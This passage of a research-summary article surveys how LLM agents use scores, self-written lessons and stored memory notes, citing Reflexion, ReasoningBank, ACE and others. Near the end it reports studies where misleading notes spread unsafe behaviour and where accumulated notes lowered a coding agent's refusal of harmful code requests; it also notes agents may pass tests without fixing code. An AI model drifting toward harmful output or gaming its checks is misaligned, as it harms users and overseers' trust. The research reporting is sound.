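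The researchers also had the model write 500 programs under each condition and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten attempts. Without the attempts in the context, 16.3% matched one by coincidence. Showing the attempts raised this to 34.3%. Adding their true scores lowered it to 30.5%, and labelling all ten attempts as failures lowered it to about 27%. With an instruction to try a different direction, it was about 30%.

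The order of the attempts mattered more than the scores. Moving the best attempt to the end of the record raised the share of programs that repeated it from 3.0% to at least 13%, while moving the worst attempt there hardly raised its share. Scores may have more influence when the model reasons in writing. When it wrote a short thought before the program, it repeated the best attempt in 5.7% of cases instead of 3.0%, and the worst in 1.3% instead of 2.5%.

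#### What the model takes from earlier attempts

If the scores add so little, the attempts must help in another way. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model benefits from text that looks like an attempt at the right task, even if the details are wrong. On MBPP+, Qwen-3.5-9B averaged 0.245 with attempts from a finished run of the loop in its context. Shuffling the lines within those programs, or inserting a token that broke their syntax, barely changed that average. Using attempts at a different problem cut it to 0.122.

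Independent first attempts worked just as well, with a score of 0.250. This is hard to reconcile with gradual learning, which should have made the later attempts more useful. In ScienceWorld, independent attempts did better than those from a finished run. The conclusion about the right task is less certain there, because attempts at other tasks were about as useful as those from the finished run.

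### Labels in worked examples

An older finding about in-context learning is similar. A classification prompt may contain a few film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples still helped because they showed the model which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and what format to use.

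However, when *Active Learning Principles for In-Context Learning with Large Language Models* (2023) chose examples that resembled the new input, random labels significantly reduced performance on almost all the datasets it tested. That makes sense, because copying the label of a very similar example is a good strategy only if the label is correct.

A model that can already recognise a positive review doesn't need correct labels in its context to do so. Similarly, a model that can identify what is wrong with a program may not need the program's score. Scores should matter more when the model has no other way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

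### A task in which the scores were essential

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested whether models learn from feedback in their context. In one of their five tasks, Banking77, a model had to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories without ever seeing a list of the categories. After each guess, the harness stated in words whether it was right. Each round had a new question, so the model couldn't just improve an old answer.

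The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B after 10,000 rounds on Banking77 and on CLINC150, a similar task with 150 categories. The model's accuracy started at about 15% on Banking77 and 9% on CLINC150.

| What the harness kept in the context | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| Only right guesses | 64.8% | 83.6% |
| Right and wrong guesses, with feedback | 18.4% | 17.0% |
| Only wrong guesses, with feedback | 6.0% | 8.2% |
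| All guesses, with reversed feedback | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| All guesses, without feedback | 3.4% | 5.6% |

Information about which guesses were right was essential here, but the model used it well only when the harness deleted the wrong guesses.

Wrong guesses help little in this task because each rules out only one of 77 categories, while a right guess identifies the correct one. An ideal model would ignore wrong guesses and do no worse than without them, but Llama did much worse, possibly because it copied the wrong categories. Wrong guesses may also have left less room for right ones, since the context window held only about 1,700 rounds.

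Larger models had the same difficulty. Monea and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion weights and measured whether accuracy rose steadily over the rounds, on a scale from −1 (steady decline) to 1 (steady rise). On Banking77, the largest model scored 0.89 with only right guesses in its context and −0.46 with both right and wrong guesses.

Giving the model fewer old guesses reduced the harm. When the harness included each past guess with a probability of only 10%, redrawn every round, Llama reached 45.8% on Banking77 with both right and wrong guesses, but still did better with only right ones, at 66.0%. The researchers suggest that models may be able to learn from mistakes only if they reason about them explicitly. The models in this test had to answer with a category straight away.

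### Better and worse outcomes than expected

Earlier research had suggested that models learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. In *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) had Claude v1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023, choose repeatedly between two slot machines. The prompt listed the result of every earlier choice. Each machine paid either 50 cents or nothing, with a fixed probability that the model didn't know.

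The researchers then fitted a standard formula from psychology to the model's choices:

new estimate = old estimate + α · (result − old estimate)

The learning rate α determines how far one result moves the estimate of what a machine pays. It was fitted separately for the two kinds of result, and was 0.87 for those better than expected and 0.10 for those worse than expected. If the estimate is 25 cents, a win raises it to 47 cents, but a loss lowers it only to 22.5 cents.

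The asymmetry depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt described some choices as made by someone else, the model learned equally from their good and bad results. When the prompt also gave the result for the machine the model hadn't chosen, the model learned more from bad results on that machine than from good ones. In both asymmetries, the model gave more weight to results that supported its own choice.

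This asymmetry is not necessarily a defect. Schubert and colleagues trained small transformers specifically to win such games, and these models developed the same asymmetry and outperformed Claude. The learning rates are also only inferred from the model's choices, and the researchers acknowledge that a different process might produce those choices. For example, a tendency to repeat earlier choices could look like weaker learning from losses.

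Claude v1.3 is long out of date, and results from a newer model, Qwen-3.5-9B, are less clear. Kwon and colleagues found that a low score changed the log-probability of the worst attempt more than a high score changed that of the best one. But in the programs the model wrote, the high score had the larger effect. So it would be unwise to assume that current models generally ignore bad outcomes, although Monea and colleagues' results show that failures can be very hard to use.

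### What could explain the disagreement

Song and colleagues can still claim that the loop beats independent attempts, sometimes by a wide margin, and that scores influence the model's internal processing. A theoretical paper, *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026), adds that attention can weight examples by their scores, much as a training algorithm would. But this requires particular model weights, which ordinary training may not produce.

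Kwon and colleagues can claim that the improvement doesn't need correct scores, at least on the tasks and models they tested. They haven't tested models known to have more than 100 billion weights, and their detailed measurements come from one small model. Their results don't contradict the 90% in the Game of 24, because Song and colleagues didn't run that experiment with random or reversed scores.

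The tasks probably account for part of the difference. Scores seem to matter most for the customer questions and the unseen abstracts, where the model depended on outside feedback. With a program, a capable model can often find the mistake by reading the code. The Game of 24 is a mixed case. The model can see that a calculation ends in 36 instead of 24, but the score for each step also shows where it went wrong, which a single score for a whole program can't do.

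The form of the score matters too. Kwon and colleagues repeated the ScienceWorld experiment with four labels, from "failure" to "success", in place of numbers. Reversing the labels clearly worsened the model's performance, whereas reversing the numbers had made no visible difference. The model evidently interpreted the words better than the numbers. On the Python problems, however, the labels affected repetition no more than the numbers did.

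### Choosing between a score, a reason and successes only

A developer who wants an agent to improve its `median` repair could put any of these into the next prompt:

- **A bare score:** the faulty function and "Reward: 0.6".
- **A score with its reason:** "Partial success: 3 of 5 tests passed. The input [1, 3] caused an index error."
- **Successes only:** correct repairs of similar functions, with no failed attempts.

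Giving the agent only a score is the weakest choice when the harness has more information. A score can't show which input failed, and the agent may copy the faulty function even if its score is low. If the harness has only a score, a plain label such as "failure" is worth adding, as are scores for individual steps where possible.

The harness can also use the scores itself to choose which attempts the model sees. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, the highest-scoring attempts were more useful than the lowest-scoring ones, but their advantage over a random selection was within the noise. Placing the best attempt last makes the model more likely to reuse it. This helps if the attempt needs only a small correction, but it could also keep the model from trying a different approach.

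Adding a reason to a score makes most sense when the reason comes from a reliable source, such as a test run. None of these studies compared a bare score with the same score plus a verified reason, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Song and colleagues compared scores with criticism written by the model itself, and the scores usually worked better. But in most of those tests the model could not check its criticism, whereas the index error in `median` is a fact.

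Showing a model only its past successes is the best-supported choice for a stream of similar tasks, such as sorting customer questions. The model needs some successes first, so it has to try varied answers early on. Monea and colleagues got varied answers by sampling more randomly or by changing which past successes the model saw in each round. With this approach, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 6.2% to 72.2% on Banking77.

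When an agent is working on a single hard problem, the harness has no successful attempts to show it until it solves the problem. The harness could show solutions to related problems instead, but the developer should first check that these solutions help, because attempts at the wrong task hurt performance on MBPP+. Without useful related solutions, the harness has to pass on what can be learned from the failures without repeating the failed text, either in a short description or in a lesson that the agent writes itself.

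## Having the agent write a lesson after a failure

A lesson doesn't have to restate the failed action, but it depends on the model's own diagnosis of the failure. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known procedure for writing lessons.

### The Reflexion procedure

Reflexion has three roles. The actor is an agent that attempts the task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and a reflection model writes the lesson. One language model can fill all three roles with different prompts, and ordinary code can also serve as the evaluator. The cycle is:

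1. The actor attempts the task.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or a failure.
3. After a failure, the reflection model reads the transcript, the score and any earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson.
4. The harness adds the lesson to a small memory, which usually holds one to three lessons, and drops the oldest if the memory is full. It then resets the task.
5. The actor starts again with the stored lessons in its context.

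The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt. The harness also needs a limit for tasks that the agent never solves. In the question-answering tests, the limit was three failed attempts in a row on the same question.

In the programming tests, the next prompt also contained the failed program and its test results, so the agent could still copy its mistake.

### Two lessons from one failure

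In the `median` repair, the actor writes the faulty line for lists of even length. The evaluator runs the tests and stops at the first failure, an `IndexError` for the list [1, 3]. The reflection model could write this useful lesson:

"For even lengths, both positions in my new line are one too high. Use the middle item and the one before it."

It could also write this one:

"A two-item list is too short for my formula. Average the two items directly in that case, and keep the formula for longer lists."

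Both lessons explain the crash, but the second is wrong. An agent that follows it writes a function that passes the test for [1, 3] but returns 3.5 instead of 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. If the tests include a longer list with an even number of items, the evaluator rejects the new attempt and the agent can write another lesson. Otherwise, the loop ends with a faulty function.

The evaluator could have prevented this by running every test after the first attempt. The wrong result for [1, 2, 3, 4] would have shown that short lists weren't the problem.

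### Reflexion's results in 2023

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion mainly with OpenAI models. These are results for GPT-4:

| Task | Without lessons | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short Python problems | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| The 50 hardest HumanEval problems, in Rust | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, short Python problems | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| 40 hard LeetCode problems | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| HotPotQA, questions that need several Wikipedia articles | 39% | 51% |

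In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, an agent based on GPT-3 solved 130 of 134 tasks over 12 rounds of learning. This was 22 percentage points better than an agent that restarted without lessons.

The programming comparisons are less informative because the baseline had only one attempt, while Reflexion could revise its program. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

An experiment on the 50 Rust problems removed the tests and the lessons in turn. GPT-4 solved 60% in a single attempt, 60% when it could revise after failed tests without writing a lesson, and 68% with both tests and lessons. With lessons but no tests, it solved 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already right and made harmful edits. Each 8-point difference is only four problems.

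Reflexion didn't help everywhere. A smaller model, starchat-beta, solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without it. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the researchers stopped after four attempts per task because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't useful. They concluded that Reflexion works poorly on tasks that require very varied attempts.

### How much depends on the evaluator

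The evaluator differed by task. In ALFWorld, a rule triggered a lesson when the agent took more than 30 actions or repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles. For HotPotQA, the harness compared each answer with the correct one, which an agent in real use wouldn't have. For programming, the model wrote up to six tests of its own.

Those self-written tests explain why results on MBPP got worse. On MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with 1% on HumanEval, so the agent submitted many faulty programs as finished. The opposite error was more common. Of the MBPP programs that failed the tests, 59% were actually correct, so any lesson written after those failures was about a mistake the agent hadn't made.

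In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested self-correction with and without an outside check. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again. In one condition, the harness used the correct answer to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer.

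| Model and test | First answer | Revision guided by the correct answer | Two rounds of unguided revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotPotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

A short calculation shows why unguided revision is risky. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, fixes a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *b* of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

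(1 − a)f − ab

At 95.5% accuracy, fixing half of the wrong answers gains 2.25 percentage points, but changing 2.4% of the right answers to wrong ones cancels that gain. A harness with access to the correct answers requests a revision only when the model is wrong, so accuracy can't fall. On multiple-choice questions, the request also rules out the option the model just chose.

Some reported benefits of self-correction came from stating the requirements more clearly in the review prompt than in the original one, as an earlier study did in a constrained writing task. When Huang and colleagues stated them clearly in the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

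#### Evidence from newer models

Newer models have not clearly removed this dependence. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that GPT-3.5 and a Claude model fixed their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix. However, each model corrected its own mistakes, so the stronger model faced a different and probably harder set.

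*Illusions of reflection* (2025) gave eight models, including the reasoning model o4-mini, an open-ended task with rules such as not copying existing test questions. Reflection improved every model's pass rate, but the models repeated the original type of failure in 85% of 567 attempts after reflecting.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, used a language model as the evaluator to check the transcript after every action. If the evaluator found a problem, the agent wrote a lesson within the same attempt. For six models, including GPT-5-mini, Grok 4 Fast and DeepSeek-R1, lessons changed the score on 250 device-control tasks by at most 1.1 points, well within the margin of error. On 25 tasks about recovering from failures, the change ranged from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 4.8, with very wide uncertainty.

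Their design may also have produced too many lessons. The published algorithm multiplies each verdict of 0 or 1 into a running score, so a single 0, even a mistaken one, keeps the score at 0 and triggers a lesson after every later action.

### Lessons compared with plain retries

An agent with lessons also gets more attempts, so it should be compared with an agent that gets the same number of attempts and no lessons. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *VRL-Bench*, using three models on 640 short computer tasks from MiniWoB and 100 WebShop purchases, with up to six attempts each. Both agents had the same first attempt. The table gives the share of tasks solved.

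| Model | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 88.9% | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5% | 85.9% | 39% | 55% |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5% | 81.2% | 50% | 46% |

Lessons helped two models and slightly hurt the third. The largest gain was 16 points, for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop (95% confidence interval: 8 to 25 points). So lessons can now help on WebShop, where Reflexion failed in 2023.

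A lesson can hurt performance by committing the agent to one explanation of its failure. In one WebShop task, the agent with lessons failed all six attempts, while the agent without them tried a different product and succeeded on its second attempt.

Bai and colleagues also varied how often an agent based on GPT-4o-mini saw its lessons. On ALFWorld, it solved 76.1% of the tasks when it saw them at every retry, 74.6% when it never did, and 81.3% when the harness withheld them a quarter of the time. These differences could be due to chance. The agent solved 15 tasks only when it always saw lessons and 13 others only when it never did.

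Lessons made the agent less repetitive. It exactly repeated an earlier sequence of actions in 11% of ALFWorld attempts with lessons, compared with 38% without them. Most of the changed attempts still failed.

On HotPotQA, plain retries solved 14 of the 64 questions the agent had first answered wrongly, and their final score was one point higher than that of lessons. In the 2023 study, plain retries had solved none. The newer model or different settings could explain the change, but plain retries are clearly a stronger alternative to lessons than the original results suggested.

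Writing and reading lessons also takes extra computation, but Bai and colleagues gave both versions the same number of attempts. Potamitis and Arora (2025) compared methods at equal cost in *Are Retrials All You Need?*, using GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Repeated attempts with ordinary step-by-step reasoning beat Reflexion within the budget on number puzzles, programming and HotPotQA. Potamitis and Arora expect Reflexion to overtake plain retries on the programming problems with a larger budget. Plain retrying also needs a reliable way to recognise a right answer, and for HotPotQA they used the hidden correct answers.

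### Does the content of the lesson matter?

If a lesson works because of its advice, replacing it with irrelevant text should remove the benefit. *SRPO* (2026) tested this on a method that uses reflections to train models. Reflections about the right problem improved the score by 7.5 points, while a generic template improved it by 2.0. Reflections about unrelated problems had about the same result as no reflections. Shuffling the words or sentences of a good reflection removed most of its benefit.

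This is good evidence that the content can matter. But the experiment involved training, so it doesn't show how much a model with fixed weights benefits from reading a lesson in its context.

*Self-Reflection in LLM Agents* (2024) compared several kinds of reflection on exam questions without retraining. Even an agent told only to try again improved significantly. Agents with explanations, instructions or worked solutions did better than those with only keywords or brief advice. The paper acknowledges that the more detailed reflections indirectly guided the agent towards the correct answer, so the extra gain may come from information that an agent wouldn't have in normal use.

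A specific and correct lesson probably makes a retry more likely to succeed, but some of the benefit attributed to lessons comes from being told the answer was wrong and trying again.

### How lessons go wrong

A model can detect a failure without diagnosing it correctly. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this with *BenchTrace*, a set of 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 correctly judged whether an attempt contained a problem about 95% of the time, but they both identified the steps where it occurred and gave the right diagnosis for fewer than 30% of the attempts.

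For errors confined to a single step, agents later avoided a similar failure in 48.5% of cases when the model's analysis was fully correct, and in 37.3% otherwise. Finding the right step was not enough, since the published figures imply a rate of only about 21% when the model found the right step but misdiagnosed the error. These are correlations, and harder failures may be both harder to diagnose and harder to avoid.

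Sometimes the model blames a step that was useful. *My FAULT* (2026), which uses self-diagnosis to assign penalties in training, gives an example from a task that required a hot tomato. The agent tried and failed three times to heat the tomato, later assumed it was hot, then examined it and found it cold. The examination led to the correction, but the model assigned it about 10% of the blame.

Even a lesson with a wrong diagnosis can help if it contains a useful fact. In an example from *Reflexion*, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug beside the lamp, walked to another desk and tried to use the lamp from there. Its lesson wrongly blamed the order in which it had looked for the two objects, but also recorded which desk the lamp was on. The next attempt succeeded.

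A lesson can also be too general. *METAREFLECTION* (Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that learned to include a person's profession when searching for them. A model could combine this with a lesson about films and produce advice to add context to any search, which may be too vague for a weaker model to apply. In the `median` repair, "Handle short lists separately" would be a similar mistake, because it turns one crash into a rule about all short lists.

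Other lessons only restate the failure. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined old Reflexion runs with GPT-3.5. In WebShop tasks where the agent kept writing nearly identical lessons, 56% of those lessons described the error ("I clicked the wrong item") without identifying which requirement the item didn't meet. On one programming problem, the agent gave the same diagnosis nine times and never identified the input that caused the failure.

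The paper's most striking result is less reliable. In 16 ALFWorld tasks, none of the 121 lessons mentioned the object the task required. The researchers inferred that object from a folder name, so an error in matching the logs to the tasks could produce the same result. The paper also reports that the agent solved these tasks after 7.6 attempts on average, but elsewhere counts all 16 as unsolved. When the researchers ran the tasks again without memory, the agent solved two on the first attempt, compared with seven and eight attempts in the original runs.

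### Designing a lesson

#### When to ask for one

The harness should ask for a lesson only after a reliable check has found a failure. In the training method from *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), the model reflects only if an external verifier rejects its answer. It is also worth checking first whether the agent was at fault. *CARE* (2026), which describes customer-service agents, collects the transcript, tool results, instructions and judge version for each failure. This keeps the system from teaching a model to work around a broken tool or a faulty judge.

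A lesson becomes more useful when plain retries keep failing in the same way.

#### What to require

The harness can supply the observed facts, and the model can add a possible cause and a next step. For `median`, the result might be:

"[1, 3] caused an index error, and [1, 2, 3, 4] returned 3.5 instead of 2.5. Both indexes may be one too high for even-length lists. Next, I will lower each by one and run all five tests."

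Code can fill in the first sentence of the lesson from the test results. Dixit and colleagues tried something similar by extracting failed actions from the transcript for the model to explain. This made the lessons much less repetitive, but the agent solved only 3 of 16 ALFWorld tasks, compared with 2 without memory. Their prompt also quoted the failed actions word for word, which the model may copy.

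The agent should label its explanation for a failure as a possible cause, because later attempts may disprove it. Checking the explanation against all the known test results can also rule out a bad one before the agent acts on it. This check can't show that a lesson is about the real task, though, and an agent may learn to pass the tests without fixing the function.

#### How many to keep

Reflexion kept at most three lessons because context windows were small in 2023. Current models have room for more, but several lessons with the same wrong diagnosis could make the agent less likely to try anything else. It makes sense to merge lessons that share a diagnosis.

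In VEX², a method by Bai and colleagues, the model also lists strategies after each failure and divides its remaining attempts between them. After one failed purchase, for instance, it assigned three attempts to a different product, two to rechecking the options of the current one and none to repeating the purchase unchanged. VEX² solved more tasks than plain retries in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 to 17 points, although the two gains for GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance.

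#### When to discard one

The harness should drop a lesson if the agent follows it and fails in the same way, or if new results contradict it. It can then run an attempt without any lessons. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes a similar step for visual puzzles. When the current idea fails badly on the example puzzles, the system can give a summary of the failure to new agents that look for a different pattern.

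Gupta and colleagues test each new set of instructions on a few tasks and return to the old set unless the new set does better. A harness with only one task to solve can't run such a test, so a successful attempt doesn't prove that the lesson helped. Deleting the lesson when the task ends is a sensible default, unless the developer can test the lesson on other tasks.

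## Keeping lessons in notes between tasks and sessions

A lesson that stays available after its task can keep an agent from repeating a mistake in another task, but the agent may also read it in situations where the lesson doesn't apply. A memory system is the part of the harness that stores notes and returns them to the context. Code controls the whole process in some systems, while others leave it to the agent. *LOCA-bench* (2026), a test of agents whose contexts keep growing, includes a memory tool that lets the model create, read, update and delete files of notes.

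ReasoningBank, Dynamic Cheatsheet and Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), all from 2025, store lessons from both failures and successes. Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) normally store only successes. Synapse keeps records of past attempts, and AWM extracts common routines from such records.

### Writing a note

The useful lesson from the `median` repair was to average the middle item and the one before it. That won't help if the agent has to repair a percentile function a month later. A more general note, such as "Check list positions on the shortest list that uses them", would help with both functions. But generalising a lesson drops some of the conditions under which it was true.

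In *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the request, the transcript and the final state of the web page after each task, and labels the attempt a success or a failure. The same model then writes up to three notes, each with a title, a one-sentence description and a few sentences of advice. It explains why the approach worked if the attempt succeeded, or what went wrong and how to prevent it if the attempt failed. The model is instructed to leave out the names of websites and the wording of the request.

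In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping details in the notes. They warn of "brevity bias", in which repeated revision turns specific advice into short, generic instructions. Notes in their method, ACE, can include working code and the peculiarities of a particular tool. How much detail to keep probably depends on how similar the tasks are. An agent that uses the same email program every day benefits from knowing its exact commands, but they won't help it on an unfamiliar website.

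A wrong label can do more harm than a vague note. If the judge accepts the faulty `median` function with the special case for two-item lists, the system stores "Treat two-item lists as a special case" as a proven strategy. In ReasoningBank's tests on a simulated online shop, 72.7% of the judge's labels were correct. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated judges of different accuracy. Success rates were similar for accuracies between 70% and 90% and highest at 100%, so the system tolerates many wrong labels, at least in tasks of this kind.

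Comparing several attempts at the same task can produce better notes. In one version of ReasoningBank, the agent makes five attempts and the model looks for differences between the successful and failed ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of a randomly chosen attempt in the shop rose from 49.7% to 53.0%. This is a small gain for five times as many attempts, though the extra attempts also give the agent more chances to solve the task.

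### Combining it with older notes

ReasoningBank has the simplest update rule:

notes after the task = notes before the task + new notes

This rule keeps every note, including outdated ones. If the agent stores "Sort orders by date to find the first purchase" and the shop later changes its order page, the old advice stays. Ouyang and colleagues chose this rule to keep the experiment simple, and suggest adding ways to merge and forget notes later.

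Dynamic Cheatsheet has a language model rewrite its collection of notes after each task. This can remove outdated advice, but a single bad rewrite can erase nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues recorded such a case on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses simulated apps such as email and files. After 60 updates, the notes contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They describe only this one case, which doesn't show how often collapse happens.

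ACE avoids full rewrites by storing each note as a separate entry with an identifier and two counters. An entry might look like this:

`note 17 | helpful: 4 | harmful: 1 | For even-length lists, test both middle positions on a two-item list.`

The update has four steps:

1. The agent attempts a task and marks which notes helped and which misled it.
2. A second role, the Reflector, reads the transcript and extracts lessons from what worked and what failed.
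3. A third role, the Curator, turns these lessons into a small set of new or changed entries.
4. Ordinary code adds the new entries, updates the old ones and removes near-duplicates.

One language model can fill all three roles. The model only proposes changes to particular entries, so it can't delete the whole collection by summarising it too briefly.

The counters are accurate only if the model correctly judges which notes helped. Models often misdiagnose their failures, as the *BenchTrace* results in the previous section showed, so an agent could blame a good note for an unrelated mistake. The software could also discard a correct note when it removes duplicates, which it finds by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. For example, "Use the item before the middle" and "Use the item after the middle" might have similar embeddings even though only one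 is correct.

### Choosing what the agent reads

A system can retrieve the notes that seem relevant to a task or include all of them every time.

To retrieve notes, ReasoningBank computes an embedding of the new request, finds the most similar earlier request and adds the notes from that task to the agent's instructions. Because it compares requests, it can miss a useful note from a task that was worded differently. For example, the request to repair a percentile function might match an earlier request about percentages more closely than the one about `median`.

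Retrieving more notes made the results worse. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 187 shop tasks:

| Earlier tasks whose notes the agent reads | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.0% |
| 1 | 49.7% |
| 2 | 46.0% |
| 3 | 45.5% |
| 4 | 44.4% |

Four sets of notes were better than none but ten tasks worse than one set. The notes from less similar tasks may have included advice that didn't apply or that contradicted the notes from the best match.

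ACE keeps a long collection of notes in the context and relies on the model to find what applies. A coding agent's file of standing instructions works the same way. The agent can't miss a note because of a poor search, but it also has to read irrelevant notes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks don't need so much text, such as the Game of 24, where a single reusable rule may be enough.

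Long notes also make every call longer, though not always much more expensive. In a test with GPT-5.1, the server could reuse earlier computation for 91.8% of the input tokens, which reduced the input cost by 82.6%. Retrieved notes can change with every task, which makes such reuse harder, but they are much shorter. ReasoningBank increased total token use by only 4.3%. Judging attempts and writing notes took about 3,700 tokens per task, but the agent needed fewer steps, which saved about 1,500.

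### How much the notes improve results

ReasoningBank improved results for all three models that Ouyang and colleagues tested on WebArena, a set of 684 tasks on simulated websites. The agent received the tasks one after another and had no access to correct answers.

| Model | Without notes | With ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
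| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

On the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified, the notes raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 34.2% to 38.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 54.0% to 57.4%. On the shop tasks, they raised the score of Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model, from 17.1% to 24.1%.

In one of these tasks, a user asked for the date of their first purchase. Without notes, the agent looked only at the "Recent Orders" table and gave the date of the latest purchase. With notes from an earlier task, it opened the full order history and found the right date.

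Zhang and colleagues compared ACE with Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, using DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion weights. Neither system had access to correct answers. The scores are averages of four completion rates.

| Notes | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 51.9% |
| ACE, starting without notes | 56.1% |
| ACE, starting with notes from training tasks | 59.5% |

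Zhang and colleagues report that ACE beats Dynamic Cheatsheet by 7.6 points, but that figure comes from the last row of the table, where ACE starts with notes and Dynamic Cheatsheet does not. When both start without notes, ACE leads by 4.2 points.

The quality of the feedback matters at least as much as the choice of system. On AppWorld, the agent could see whether its code ran, but in two financial tests the only reliable check was the correct answer. When the systems received that answer after each question, Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the model's average accuracy from 69.1% to 71.8%, and ACE raised it to 76.6%. Without the answers, Dynamic Cheatsheet lowered it to 65.4%. ACE still raised it to 72.9%, but only because it did well on the test that involved calculations. On the other test, labeling items in financial documents, ACE lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

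#### What happens without notes from failures

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether storing failures helps. They ran ReasoningBank on the shop tasks with notes from successes only, then from both successes and failures. They also added failures to Synapse and AWM.

| System | Successes only | Successes and failures |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | 40.6% | 41.7% |
| AWM | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| ReasoningBank | 46.5% | 49.7% |

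Without its notes on failures, ReasoningBank completed six fewer of the 187 tasks, a drop of 3.2 percentage points. It still did 7.5 points better than an agent without notes, so most of the benefit came from notes on successes. The other two systems' results changed by two and four tasks. All three differences are small enough that they could be due to chance.

The pattern is still plausible. AWM looks for routines worth repeating, and a failed attempt doesn't provide one. ReasoningBank uses a separate prompt to turn each failure into advice on how to avoid it. A developer who wants to store failures should therefore store them as advice on what the agent should do differently.

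### How stored errors spread

An agent that retrieves a record of a similar task tends to do what the record describes, which researchers call experience-following. This is why notes work, but it also leads the agent to repeat mistakes in its notes. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, cite a 2025 study by Xiong and others which found that errors in memory grow this way over long tasks. The agent copies a stored error, the system stores the new attempt, and the next search can find two records with the same error.

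If the `median` agent had stored its special case for two-item lists, it might write a similar special case in the percentile function, which could also pass weak tests. The collection would then contain two apparent successes, and a reader could mistake the second for independent confirmation of the first.

Xie and colleagues built a benchmark to measure this process. In its first part, a user asks for advice on subjects such as health, money or privacy, and the agent can read both correct and misleading notes. The misleading ones are mostly accurate but leave out a condition or generalise too far. For example, one note records that a user once agreed to an app's privacy policy, and the agent takes this as consent to all later versions. Each of the 108 cases has three rounds with related questions, and the system stores every answer as a new note.

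Three models also answered the questions without notes, which shows how much of the problem comes from memory. In the third round, the models gave unsafe answers in 51% of cases on average without notes and in 75% with them. This high rate doesn't apply to ordinary collections, because the researchers deliberately filled the ones they tested with misleading material.

The second part has 83 cases in which the agent carries out tasks with tools. The agent's notes describe earlier runs that contained an error, such as sharing a document without checking the recipient. The notes made almost no difference. For the two models tested both ways, the average rate of unsafe behaviour in the third round was 89% without notes and 87% with them. The rate also rose from round to round without notes, so the later tasks may have been harder.

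### Learning what earns a good rating

Notes can also change an agent's behaviour even when they contain no false statements. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use the word "misevolution" for harmful changes that result from an agent's own learning. They study several forms, including one where the weights stay fixed and only the notes change.

Their first memory test used a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through SWE-bench Verified three times and summarised its strategies. The researchers then gave it another benchmark's requests for harmful code, first without the strategies in its context and then with them. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

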